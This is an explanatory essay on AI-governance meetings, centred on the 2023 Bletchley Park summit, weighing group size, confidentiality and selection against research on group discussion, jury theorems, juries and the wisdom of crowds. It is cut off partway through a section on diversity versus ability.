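# Small, closed expert meetings on AI risk: the arguments for and against

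## What is a small, closed expert meeting?

Researchers, companies and governments discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) partly in closed meetings, where attendance is by invitation and the discussion is not public. One of these, the first AI Safety Summit, caused a public dispute. The British government held it at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023 and limited it to around 100 participants, which it said would ensure "a small and focused discussion" (UK government, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners protested in a letter to the prime minister, which described a "closed door" event that large technology companies dominated (Open Rights Group, *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, 2023).

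This dispute mixes three variables: size (how many people attend), privacy (how much of the meeting outsiders cannot see) and selection (whom the organisers invite, and by what rule). Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit for the government, defended its size and selection in posts that Tech Monitor reported. He said there would be about 100 guests, and that the only companies among them would be those building the most powerful models. He could have made either choice without the other. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, objected to both privacy and selection, in this case industry's share of the seats, when he warned of a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry".

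Most of the protest concerned how guests were selected. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, complained that unions and civil society lacked proper representation. Inviting another hundred guests by the same rule, or filming every session, would not have fixed that. Ekaterina Almasque, a venture capital investor, also objected to the selection, but on behalf of start-ups. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) later described the discussion as "broad and inclusive". This does not strictly contradict the government's earlier use of the word "small", since a group of a hundred people can be varied, but it leaves open whether this group was varied enough.

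A meeting's size, privacy and expertise need to be considered separately because the evidence on each comes from different sources. An experiment that varies the size of a group cannot show whether its members would speak less frankly in front of a reporter, and findings on group size or frankness cannot show whether the right people attended.

### How many people is small?

Psychologists who study groups in a laboratory usually use "small group" to mean about five people. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review of the evidence on dialogues between hostile communities, gives 15 to 20 participants as typical of the small-group format, which it contrasts with national dialogues of hundreds or even thousands. For the hosts at Bletchley Park, small meant about a hundred. A result obtained with five people in a laboratory may also hold for a hundred ministers and executives,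 but somebody has to show that it does.

Diplomats count states instead of people, which makes "small" even harder to define. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) propose that a core group handle the governance of the most advanced AI at future summits. Their list of possible members has 16 entries, counting the European Union as one. That is few compared with the 193 member states that the United Nations convened in Geneva in 2026 for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But the group might not be small in the psychologist's sense, because each delegation may bring several people and the proposal also includes AI companies.

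Large meetings also contain small ones, such as the roundtables at Bletchley Park. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, advises splitting off a working group when the main group reaches deadlock. Expert work doesn't have to be small, and a written report can include more contributors than a conversation can. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations and three international bodies.

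### What may outsiders learn?

"Closed" is an even looser word than "small", because privacy has four parts and an organiser can decide each separately:

- who may attend;
- whether outsiders learn who attended;
- whether they learn who said what;
- whether they learn what the meeting concluded.

At the Bletchley Park summit, admission and much of the discussion were "closed door", but the guest list and conclusions were public. Admission was by invitation. The UK government, in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), published the confirmed attendees, the programme and the declaration that the participating countries agreed, and it offered a livestream of the keynote speeches. Its roundtable summaries, also in *AI Safety Summit 2023*, give only the main points and themes of each discussion.

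Meetings that hide who said what usually do so under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute of international affairs where it originated in 1927. Under Chatham House's definitive wording, participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. Suppose an engineer hears at such a meeting that companies often cut safety tests short. She may repeat the claim the next day, even in print, but she may not name the person who made it or attribute it to "someone at OpenAI", since that would reveal the speaker's affiliation.

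Chatham House (2024), in its code of conduct for members, places the Rule between "on the record", where a listener may quote the speaker by name, and "off the record", where nobody may publish the information. The institute uses the Rule for only a small proportion of its own meetings, and intends it for occasions when loyalty to an employer, a party or a government might otherwise keep people from speaking freely. It can expel a member who breaks the Rule on its premises, but it accepts no responsibility for breaches at other people's events, where the Rule depends on participants keeping their word.

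The Rule protects "any other participant" as well as speakers, so read literally it forbids publishing the participant list. The Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), an explanatory sheet for a trade conference, follows this reading, although it allows organisers to name speakers when they publicise a meeting. Guest and colleagues recommend the Rule outright for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, but they treat hiding the participant list as a separate decision and are less sure about it. They think secrecy lowers the political risk of attending and stops one controversial participant from tainting the rest, but also denies participants credit for being seen to work on safety. They suggest naming some participants and saying openly that the list is partial.

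Their advice on conclusions leans the other way, towards publishing a readout, a short public statement of what a closed meeting discussed or concluded. If experts in both countries say publicly that they are worried, each side has less reason to assume that the other will ignore the problem. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings of leading scientists, goes further and names the people who signed at each session. The Forum for Cooperation on AI took another approach in July 2026. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), Brookings published the briefing that participants had received, while the Chatham House Rule kept their remarks anonymous.

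### Official, track 1.5 and track II talks

Selection covers the capacity in which people attend as well as their names. In official talks, or track 1, the participants represent their governments and can commit them. The AI dialogue that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to establish in September 2026, which The Straits Times, in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, describes, belongs here. Track II talks are unofficial: people from rival countries speak for themselves, and no government takes part. Track 1.5 adds officials who attend in a personal capacity. (Velasco and colleagues also write of a "Track 1" and a "Track 2", but they mean two parts of a summit programme.)

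Jennifer Staats's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, published by the United States Institute of Peace, explains that officials in track 1.5 talks can depart from their government's talking points, try out an idea before it becomes policy, and keep a channel open if official negotiations collapse. Track II discussion can be even more open because no officials are in the room, but track II participants lack official authority. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) insists that they do not represent the state and should not try to. It also records the suspicion that they are "meddlesome amateurs" who may leave the other side believing that an official position has shifted.

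The extent to which participants speak in a personal capacity also varies. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government than American participants have to theirs, which limits what they can say and affects how others interpret it. To change policy, unofficial discussions also have to reach officials, a step practitioners call "transfer". This can be as modest as a confidential memo. USIP's example of transfer on the largest scale is the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which grew out of track II talks that became official.

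### What is the meeting for?

Nobody can test the claim that small, closed meetings produce progress without first specifying the kind of progress. A meeting may have any of four aims, and success means something different for each.

The simplest aim is to exchange information. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing, visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 to brief the company's staff. Progress towards this aim means that participants learn something true and useful, and that it reaches people who can act on it. However, Guest and colleagues worry that technical experts discussing safety will also pass on methods for building more powerful systems.

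A group has more to do when it forms a judgement, because its members must decide what the information amounts to. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report with Casper and Mindermann (2026) as lead writers, is linked to a two-day scientific exchange in May 2026, and the contributors gave their views as individuals. Such a group makes progress if it reaches a judgement closer to the truth than its members would have reached separately, and is honest about what remains uncertain. Agreement alone is weak evidence of progress, because a group can agree on a mistake.

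When the aim of a meeting is to negotiate a commitment, progress can be measured by the depth of the agreement, which is how far it requires the parties to change what they would have done anyway, and by its durability, which is how long they keep it. Talks that nearly produce an agreement make no progress by these measures. For example, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Such talks might still have taught the companies something about each other, which would be a different kind of progress.

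Building trust is the hardest aim to assess, since the benefit may appear only years later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, gives an example in which AI agents get into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries, and the other has to convince it that this is not a deliberate attack. Trust has grown if that assurance is believable, and friendly dinners are at best a means to that end. Many organisers still put relationships first. In a survey of more than 100 USIP-funded dialogue projects, cited by Fisher and colleagues, more than half aimed mainly at relationships and over 30 per cent at concrete proposals.

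The aims can conflict. A negotiator has reason to conceal what she would settle for, whereas people forming a joint judgement need to share their doubts. Guest and colleagues therefore want organisers to encourage "collaborative truth-seeking" and avoid the atmosphere of a negotiation. The Bletchley Park summit had five official objectives, including a shared understanding of the risks, measures that individual organisations should take, and a showcase of how safe AI could be used for good. The shared understanding is a judgement, and the measures are close to commitments. The showcase fits none of the four aims because it is meant for people outside the meeting.

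### The case for and the case against

Supporters of small, closed meetings argue that few people understand the most capable AI systems, fewer can change how companies build them, and a conversation among those few will get further than one that has to address every grievance about technology. They think universal forums lose focus and struggle to agree on anything. They also argue that privacy lets a company scientist admit a doubt, or an American and a Chinese expert concede a point that neither government has conceded, and that it removes the reward for taking positions to impress an audience outside the room. As a precedent, they cite the Pugwash Conferences, private meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, credits these meetings with influencing several arms-control treaties. Supporters also deny that inviting the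 largest companies favours them. Clifford argued that firms building potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, and that firms with a narrower focus should be free to innovate.

Opponents argue that experts will misjudge the problem without the affected public, meaning the people who bear the consequences of a decision but have no seat where it is made. AI already affects who gets hired and fired, and these people know things about the harm that no laboratory scientist knows. The protesters at Bletchley Park thought the meeting there had already misjudged the problem by dwelling on speculative catastrophes while public bodies were using error-prone automated systems on citizens. Opponents also object that the companies under discussion help decide which risks count, while privacy prevents anyone outside from checking what they argued for. Even Guest and colleagues, who favour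 confidentiality for the talks they have in mind, accept that it may reduce accountability in significant and harmful ways. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Opponents do not think that adding a few ministers and professors to the labs solves the problem. They say such a meeting still lacks legitimacy, which is the acceptance of a decision as rightly made even by people who may dislike its content, and they do not believe that experts can supply it on other people's behalf.

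## Does discussion get worse as a group grows?

Some simple arithmetic supports the case for small meetings. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each person can pair with n−1 others and multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice. If only one person speaks at a time, the average speaking time is the length of the meeting divided by n. If a two-day meeting leaves 12 hours for talk, eight people form 28 pairs and average 90 minutes of speaking time each, while a hundred people form 4,950 pairs and average about seven minutes.

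The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group, so the time available to each pair shrinks much faster than the time available to each person. Divided evenly, the 12 hours would give each of the 28 pairs in a group of eight about 26 minutes to settle a disagreement, and each of the 4,950 pairs in a group of 100 less than nine seconds. No real meeting divides its time like this, and many pairs have nothing to settle. A lecture works well with a thousand people. The lack of time per pair is a problem for large meetings only when participants need to answer one another, as they do when they form a joint judgement or negotiate.

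### What each extra person costs

Extra people also bring extra knowledge. The psychologist Ivan Steiner described this trade-off in 1972, and Fay (2000) explains it in a doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Group Size Upon Influence and Process in Group Communication*. A group achieves what its members could achieve by combining their abilities as well as possible, minus "process losses", the costs of coordinating and getting along. Each newcomer adds ability but also a link to every existing member, so a group that grows from two to three goes from one link to three. At some size the losses outgrow the gains. Fay cites Ringelmann's rope-pulling study, in which groups pulled with less force than the sum of their members' separate best efforts, and the shortfall rose in proportion to the number of pairs of members. Rope-pulling is a poor model of discussion, though, because people pulling a rope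 don't learn from each other.

The most visible loss as a discussion group grows is that many people stop talking. Earlier researchers found that in groups of ten or more, the four or five most talkative members produce most of the speech. Fay saw something similar in closed meetings of senior bankers about the coming European single currency. Confidentiality prevented him from recording them, so he noted by hand who spoke after whom. The first three meetings had eight people each and a professional facilitator, whose job included drawing out quiet members. Even so, only five of the 28 pairs in each meeting exchanged turns with any regularity. Two people said nothing in the first meeting, and in the second everyone who spoke was talking to the same person. One overbearing banker could produce this pattern in a group of any size, so it took an experiment to separate the effect of group size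 from that of personality.

### Groups of five and groups of ten

Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000), in *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, randomly assigned 150 undergraduates to ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. The students read about a journalism student who had plagiarised his final-year thesis, then ranked 13 issues by their importance to the case. These included the extent of the plagiarism, the quality of the student's earlier work and the university's responsibility to students who had not cheated. Each group then discussed the case for about 20 minutes, playing the part of a university committee. Afterwards, the students separated and ranked the issues again, this time according to what they thought the group had decided, even if they disagreed.

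The researchers compared these second rankings, adjusting for how much the students had agreed beforehand. In groups of five, students agreed most with the people they had exchanged the most turns with, and the most talkative person had no special influence. In groups of ten, students agreed more with the most talkative person than with the fifth most talkative, and it made no difference whom they had exchanged turns with.

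The gaps were moderate. Fay reports them on a transformed scale, where 1 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.76. Members of the small groups scored 1.00 with their frequent partners and 0.86 with the others. In the large groups, the other members scored 1.02 with the dominant speaker and 0.82 with the fifth-ranked speaker. The closer match with the dominant speaker does not prove persuasion, because a person who talks a lot may simply be good at judging what the group thinks. But when the students gave their own opinions two weeks later, members of the large groups were still closer to the dominant speaker than to the fifth-ranked one, which looks more like persuasion.

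The groups of five and ten also talked differently. Members interrupted 31 per cent of turns in the groups of five, compared with 25 per cent in the groups of ten, and the average turn was shorter, at 16.8 words compared with 22.0. Small groups also had more back-and-forth. The first speaker in a three-turn sequence took the third turn as well 42 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in large groups, and the difference remained after a correction for chance. Fay and colleagues conclude that discussion is a dialogue in groups of five and a series of monologues in groups of ten. The evidence on interruptions is the weakest, because the difference was not statistically reliable when Fay compared whole groups instead of single turns. He also found that the larger groups jumped between issues more often, which he attributes to people waiting for a chance to speak and making their point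 after the conversation has moved on. Nine of the 100 students in the larger groups never took a turn.

Members agreed equally well about what their group had decided in both sizes of group, so these findings don't show that the larger discussions failed. In the groups of ten, however, that agreement centred on one person. It is unclear whether either size made better recommendations, because a plagiarism case has no correct ranking to compare them with.

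### What outsiders can follow

The students in small groups agreed less with people they had only overheard, perhaps because they stopped paying attention when they were not involved, or perhaps because the speakers talked in a way that only their immediate partner could follow. To test these explanations, Fay and colleagues played the recordings to 100 people who had not taken part. Each listener heard one group of five and one group of ten, and ranked the 13 issues after each. If the listeners responded differently to the two recordings, inattention by the original members could not be the reason.

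The outsiders agreed with one another more about what the larger groups had decided than about what the smaller groups had, and they sided with the dominant speaker only in the larger groups. The researchers infer that people in a group of ten address the whole room, while people in a group of five address the person they are in conversation with. In an example Fay gives from the transcripts, a student in a group of five raised the plagiarist's motives by saying little more than that she had written down "his reasons". A student in a group of ten made the same point but spelled out possible reasons, such as insecurity or a wish to make sure of a first-class degree.

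People who have to act on a small meeting they didn't attend may struggle to follow the reasoning of five experts even with a complete recording, because the experts left out whatever the others already understood. Publishing a transcript would therefore not fully solve the problem, and a readout that lists only themes would help less. The organisers would also have to write down the reasons. Fay recommends that small groups circulate a memorandum of what they agreed, since their own members come away with different impressions. He thinks groups of ten can do without one because everybody follows the dominant speaker, but this is less convincing, since ten people who remember the same version of a meeting can all be wrong about what it decided.

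The finding needs replicating before organisers rely on it. When Fay compared whole discussions, the outsiders' better agreement about the larger groups was no longer statistically reliable, although their tilt towards the dominant speaker still was.

### Where does the change come?

The experiment did not test group sizes between five and ten. In *Seeing eye to eye*, a review of their work on groups, Carletta, Anderson and Garrod (2002) report a first attempt to do so. They recorded three groups each of six, seven and eight people and measured the length of speaking turns. The groups of seven resembled the groups of five, and the groups of eight resembled the groups of ten. The researchers argue that process losses alone cannot explain such an abrupt change, since losses should build up gradually as the number of pairs grows. The evidence for this is thin, with only nine groups and a single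 measure, and they call the result preliminary.

Casual conversation has an even lower size limit. Dunbar, Launay and colleagues (2016), in *Functional Benefits of (Modest) Alcohol Consumption*, observed 65 people in seven pubs for 20 minutes each, using speech and eye contact to decide who was part of a conversation. The average conversation had 3.44 people, and earlier studies they cite put the usual maximum at about four. As the group grew, unbroken stretches of talk became shorter and more people dropped out. Carletta and colleagues describe an earlier study by Dunbar, which found that groups of students in a cafeteria split at roughly five. People in pubs and cafeterias have no agenda and can turn to a neighbour whenever they are bored. A chair can keep eight or ten people in a single conversation, but most of them will spend most of it listening.

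Group size can change how people talk without changing the result. In another experiment, 27 groups of two, three or four students had to agree on answers to problems chosen to provoke strong opinions. The larger groups used more words, talked faster and shared the talking less equally, but they took the same time and reached the same solutions as the smaller ones. The experiment didn't test groups of five or more, so we can't tell from it what happens at ten. It does show that counting words or interruptions is a poor substitute for checking what a group produced.

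### From student groups to AI meetings

The students in these experiments had never met, had nothing at stake and talked for 20 minutes. Experts at a two-day meeting may know each other's work, read papers in advance and come back after lunch to a point they missed in the morning. These differences could make a group of ten experts work better than the student groups did. Fay accepted that students have little investment in such tasks and wanted someone to repeat the experiments with real groups.

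Differences in rank can reduce the benefit of keeping a group small. The students were equals, whereas a meeting on AI may include both a minister and a junior researcher. Carletta and colleagues describe a study of 21 meetings in four British manufacturing companies, with four to ten people at each. When one person was in charge, the boss talked with one subordinate at a time, however small the group. Small groups of equals talked freely, but in groups of equals with more than about eight people, someone came to dominate without being appointed. Few of the larger meetings were between equals, so the study cannot cleanly separate the effect of size from that of rank. In a telecommunications company, the most senior person spoke most in four of six face-to-face meetings and in all four audio conferences. An organiser who cuts the guest list to six and then asks a minister to run the discussion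 may therefore lose most of the benefit, especially if the meeting is online.

The bigger problem is that the change Fay and colleagues found lies somewhere between five people and ten, while the Bletchley Park summit had about a hundred. Both a hundred and a thousand are far past that change, so the experiments support a meeting of about seven people but can't be used to defend a closed summit of a hundred over a meeting of a thousand. Comparing speaking time doesn't settle the question either. In 12 hours, a hundred people could speak for an average of seven minutes each and a thousand for 43 seconds, but if a handful of people do most of the talking in both meetings, hardly anyone speaks for close to the average time.

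The best group size depends on the purpose of the meeting. Fay and colleagues suggest small groups when the range of members' opinions matters, and large ones when a leader wants to spread a particular view. A briefing, like the one Concordia AI gave at OpenAI, suffers little from a large audience and may even benefit if speakers explain themselves more fully to it. A large group is more of a problem when members have to judge how dangerous a system is, because the person who talks most may not be the best informed.

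### Can a large meeting split up?

However, a large meeting can split into smaller conversations. The Bletchley Park summit held roundtables, and the two-track summit that Velasco and colleagues propose would also divide the participants. If the hundred-person meeting spent 10 of its 12 hours in 20 parallel working groups of five, each person could speak for two hours instead of seven minutes, and nobody would be excluded.

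One drawback of splitting up is that each group gets only six minutes of the remaining two hours to report on ten hours of discussion. The 20 groups also contain only 200 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so 96 per cent of pairs never work together. The organisers could reshuffle the groups, but each person meets at most four new people per round, so it would take at least 25 rounds for everyone to meet. Fitting those rounds into the ten hours would leave at most 24 minutes for each, which is hardly longer than the students had for their plagiarism case.

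The person who reports back also gains influence. No study here tests this directly, but Carletta and colleagues describe a close parallel in video meetings between a car manufacturer and a parts supplier. Several people at each site shared one computer, and most of the talk between the sites went through whoever sat at the keyboard. The others often had to give that person their points to repeat. In the researchers' later simulation with engineers, everyone talked about equally within their own site, but the people at the keyboards again dominated the exchange of essential information between sites. A working group's rapporteur is in much the same position, and has to explain to outsiders a conversation that the members held for each other.

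Organisers can reduce these problems by choosing carefully who meets whom. Carletta and colleagues warn that when a group cannot meet as a whole, people from the same part of an organisation come to understand each other better than they understand the rest. They also surveyed 80 British primary health care teams. In the large teams, staff thought they worked together better when doctors met more often with nurses employed by outside health authorities. The total amount of communication made no difference. The correlations were weak and the staff were rating themselves, but the result is still a reason to put company engineers and regulators in the same working group rather than give each profession its own.

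Process losses also depend on the task. They are small when people can divide it and large when they have to work it out together. One group can review methods for testing AI models while another considers how companies should report accidents, and neither loses much by working separately. But if one group decides which test results are alarming and another decides what governments should do about them, each needs to understand the other's reasoning, which takes more than six minutes to explain.

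## Do small groups judge more accurately than large ones?

Many questions, unlike the plagiarism case, have a right answer, so researchers can compare how accurately groups of different sizes judge them. The oldest mathematical result about such questions, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, favours large groups. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each member of a group has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Suppose also that the members' answers are statistically independent, so that knowing whether one member is right doesn't help you predict whether the others are. Under these conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the probability that a majority vote is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

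The probability that a majority is right is the sum of the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the members are right. If n members are each independently right with probability p, the probability that exactly k of them are right is C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k people from n. For five people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the probability is 34.6 per cent that exactly three are right, 25.9 per cent for four and 7.8 per cent for all five, so the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. For 101 people with the same individual accuracy, the figure is about 98 per cent, because chance errors are less likely to add up to a majority in a larger group.

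Real crowds gain less than this. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, an online experiment with more than 500,000 responses to 1,000 questions, found that the crowd's answer was on average more accurate than about 65 per cent of individual answers. About a third of individual answers were better, so it is tempting to look for the people who gave them.

Supporters of expert meetings can also object that Condorcet assumed all voters were equally likely to be right. Suppose three experts are each right 80 per cent of the time, so that their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If two newcomers who are right only 55 per cent of the time join them, the majority of five is right about 85 per cent of the time. But if 200 such newcomers join, the figure rises to about 94 per cent. These figures all assume that members make their mistakes independently.

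### When everyone has read the same papers

People who have never met will still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence or learned the same methods. A secret ballot doesn't help, because it only stops voters from influencing one another. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) model groups that judge from a single body of evidence, as they think many expert panels do. As such a group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100 per cent.

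Suppose instead that all the members read the same test results, which point to the wrong answer one time in five, and that each member has a two-in-three chance of drawing the conclusion the results support. Each member is still right 60 per cent of the time (4/5 × 2/3 + 1/5 × 1/3 = 3/5). A majority of five is right about 67 per cent of the time, almost as often as in Condorcet's case. But a majority of 101 is right only 80 per cent of the time, rather than 98, and adding more members would not improve on that.

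A room of AI researchers who trained in the same few departments and follow the same papers comes close to this case. In the example, the last 50 of the 101 members add less than one percentage point to the group's accuracy. This weakens the case for a very large meeting of similar experts, although 101 of them are still more accurate than five. Their agreement is also worth less, because if they all rely on the same evidence, voting cannot show them that it is misleading. Adding one person who has run a different kind of test may be more useful than adding 50 who know only the same evidence.

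### When a moderate size wins

A small group can judge more accurately than a large one only if some questions mislead most people. In a set of 100 yes-or-no questions, each person might be right 80 per cent of the time on 60 of them and 40 per cent of the time on the other 40. On average, one person answering alone would then get 64 right, a majority vote of seven people almost 70, and a majority vote of 101 people 61. On the easy questions, the majority of seven is right 97 per cent of the time, so extra members can add at most three percentage points. On the misleading questions, extra members make the majority more likely to be wrong, and its accuracy falls from 29 per cent with seven people to 2 per cent with 101.

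Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos studied this effect using simulations and mathematical analysis in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* (2015), and published a fuller version in 2018. In their models, moderate-sized groups are the most accurate when they vote by simple majority, their members are randomly selected, most questions are easy but some mislead most members, and nobody can tell in advance which are which. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic is a professor, puts the best size at around five to seven. The advantage disappears if groups average numerical estimates instead of voting. Galesic (2017) notes in lecture slides that a larger group then always has a smaller error, as long as it is diverse.

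Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, reached a similar result by modelling animals that choose by majority vote between two options, such as two patches of food. Each animal follows either a cue it has sampled independently or a cue the whole group shares. Larger groups keep getting more accurate only if, on average, more than half the members follow an independent cue that is right.

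A small panel can judge more accurately than a very large one when many members rely on the same source. Suppose each member of a panel on AI has a 60 per cent chance of relying on her own tests, which are right 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise follows a famous paper that everyone has read. In a very large panel, about 48 per cent of members will reach the right answer through their own tests. The paper's followers raise the correct vote to 88 per cent if the paper is right, but if it is wrong, the correct vote stays at 48 per cent and the panel gets the answer wrong. The panel is therefore only as reliable as the paper. If the paper is right half the time, so is the panel, even though each member alone would be right 68 per cent of the time. A panel of seven would be right about 73 per cent of the time, because in a small panel the members whose own tests are right often form a majority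 by chance, even when the paper is wrong.

Kao and Couzin found that ever-larger groups do best in only 31 per cent of the combinations of p and r. That figure counts every combination as equally likely, so it doesn't estimate how often larger groups do best in real life. When they modelled a single cue whose reliability rose and fell for everybody at once, the best group size was usually either one individual or an unlimited number, and rarely a moderate size. The animals in their models also never discuss anything, whereas discussion is the purpose of an expert meeting.

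### Many small debates

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first wrote down their own estimates. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49.2 per cent less error than the average of the 1,400 initial estimates.

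A second chance to think does not explain this, because on questions that the groups hadn't discussed, people's new estimates reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 per cent. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed more to their agreement than averaging their estimates or following the most confident person. Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but moved the groups' estimates further apart, which made averaging across groups more valuable.

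The experiment supports combining the answers of several small discussions rather than relying on one. One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five independent estimates, and the advantage appeared only when the researchers combined at least three groups. A closed expert meeting is usually one group, and if it divides into working groups after joint briefings, those groups have already lost some of their independence. Dividing can still improve accuracy. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* presents another model of animal groups, in which subgroups lose some of their members' information but can also reduce the influence of a cue that everyone shares.

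### Juries and medical panels

In the 1970s, the US Supreme Court concluded that juries of fewer than 12 were constitutional if they performed no differently from juries of 12. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies that compared juries of 6 and 12, covering 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer and failed to reach a verdict more often. They may also have remembered the testimony more accurately.

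These findings don't show that 12 people reach the right verdict more often than six, because nobody knows for certain which defendants were guilty. Researchers sometimes compare the jury's verdict with the one the judge would have given, but judges make mistakes too. *Does Jury Size Matter?* (Waters, 2004) describes a California study in which juries of 8 and 12 did not differ significantly in how often they disagreed with the judge. In most trials the evidence clearly favours one side, so juries of different sizes would usually agree. Richard Lempert, who examined the early studies, calculated that they would disagree in at most 14 per cent of cases, so a study needs a great many trials to detect any effect of size.

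The effect of size on consistency is clearer. Waters cites a calculation by Saks that halving a jury from 12 to 6 increases the standard error of its damages awards by 41 per cent. The standard error is the typical distance between a jury's award and what the whole population would award. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of jurors, so halving the jury multiplies it by the square root of two, or about 1.41.

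Small juries are also more likely to leave out minority groups. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009), an analysis of 277 civil trials, found that jury size had a substantial effect on minority representation. Boyce (2021), in *Time to Reflect*, reports that 28.1 per cent of six-member juries had no Black juror, compared with 2.1 per cent of 12-member juries. A dissenting juror is more likely to have an ally on a larger jury, which makes it easier to resist pressure to conform. This might explain why larger juries deadlocked more often in Saks and Marti's data, but Boyce cites later research that found no such difference.

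Panels that write medical guidelines resemble AI panels more closely, because their members have to interpret incomplete evidence. Few experiments have directly tested how their size matters. In *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (1998), a review for Britain's National Health Service, Murphy, Black and colleagues judged that reliability probably falls quickly below about six members and that adding members above about 12 brings diminishing returns. Reliability here means that a second panel would reach the same conclusion, though both could be wrong. A 1978 analysis by Robin Hogarth, summarised in *Collective intelligence of random small crowds*, also found limited gains beyond 8 to 12 members. Murphy and colleagues also found that clinicians tend to favour procedures they perform themselves. Replacing five surgeons with ten would make the panel's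 answer more reliable without removing that bias, and the same may be true of a panel of AI developers judging their own models.

### What like-minded groups miss

A group can fail to use what its members know. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best choice given all the information. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the facts in that candidate's favour among the members, fewer than a quarter did, although each group collectively had every fact. Psychologists call this distribution of information a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by pooling what each of them alone knows. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012 and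 found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

Simple probability partly explains why groups, especially large ones, are more likely to discuss facts that everyone knows than facts known to only one member. Suppose each member independently has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows. In a group of five, a fact known to everyone has an 83 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7^5). In a group of ten, the chance is 97 per cent. A fact known to only one member has a 30 per cent chance in either group, or lower if she has less chance to speak in the larger one. A meeting on AI might therefore discuss test results that everyone has read and never hear about a failed safety test that one company has not published.

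Like-minded groups also tend to become more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They had residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss questions that included a climate change treaty in small groups from their own city. Afterwards, the liberals were more in favour of the treaty, the conservatives were more against it, and members of the same group differed less in their private opinions. One reason is that people in such groups mostly hear new arguments for the side they already lean towards. If researchers who fear AI invite only each other, they may leave more afraid without learning anything new about AI. Optimistic executives who meet only each other may likewise leave more relaxed.

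Navajas and colleagues saw groups move apart in a similar way, which helped because opposite errors could cancel when they averaged several groups. A single closed meeting has no other groups to average with, so its errors cannot cancel in this way. But discussion does not always push people to extremes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Becker and colleagues that social influence made crowds more accurate and less polarised even when their members had political biases.

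### Can diversity beat ability?

If similar experts share blind spots, an organiser might do better to invite a more varied group, even if its members are less able. Lu Hong and Scott Page made a famous argument for this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, agents searched for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value. Each agent had three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 9. It checked the points that many places ahead, moved when it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. In a group, another agent then continued from where the last one had stopped. Ten randomly chosen agents beat the ten best individual performers by about two points on a 100-point scale, because the best performers had similar step lengths and got stuck in the same places.

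Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random group will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best individuals if three conditions hold: no agent always finds the best solution alone, some agent can improve on any solution short of the best, and the groups are drawn from a very large pool.

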